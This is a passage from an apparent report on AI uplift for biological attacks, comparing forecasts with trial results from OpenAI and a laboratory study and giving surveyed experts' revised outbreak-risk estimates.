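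The forecast therefore looks too early at two years and remains unproven at three. Anthropic's more modest claim from July 2023, that models probably gave attackers a small advantage over the internet alone, has better support. OpenAI's trial of GPT-4 and the laboratory trial both estimated a small advantage, although both results were also consistent with none.

After seeing the results, the people Parry and colleagues surveyed changed their view of the danger only slightly. Their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They expected 7% of novices with models to complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If a new trial instead found that 25% completed them with models and 5% without, their median estimate of the risk would rise to 0.7%.
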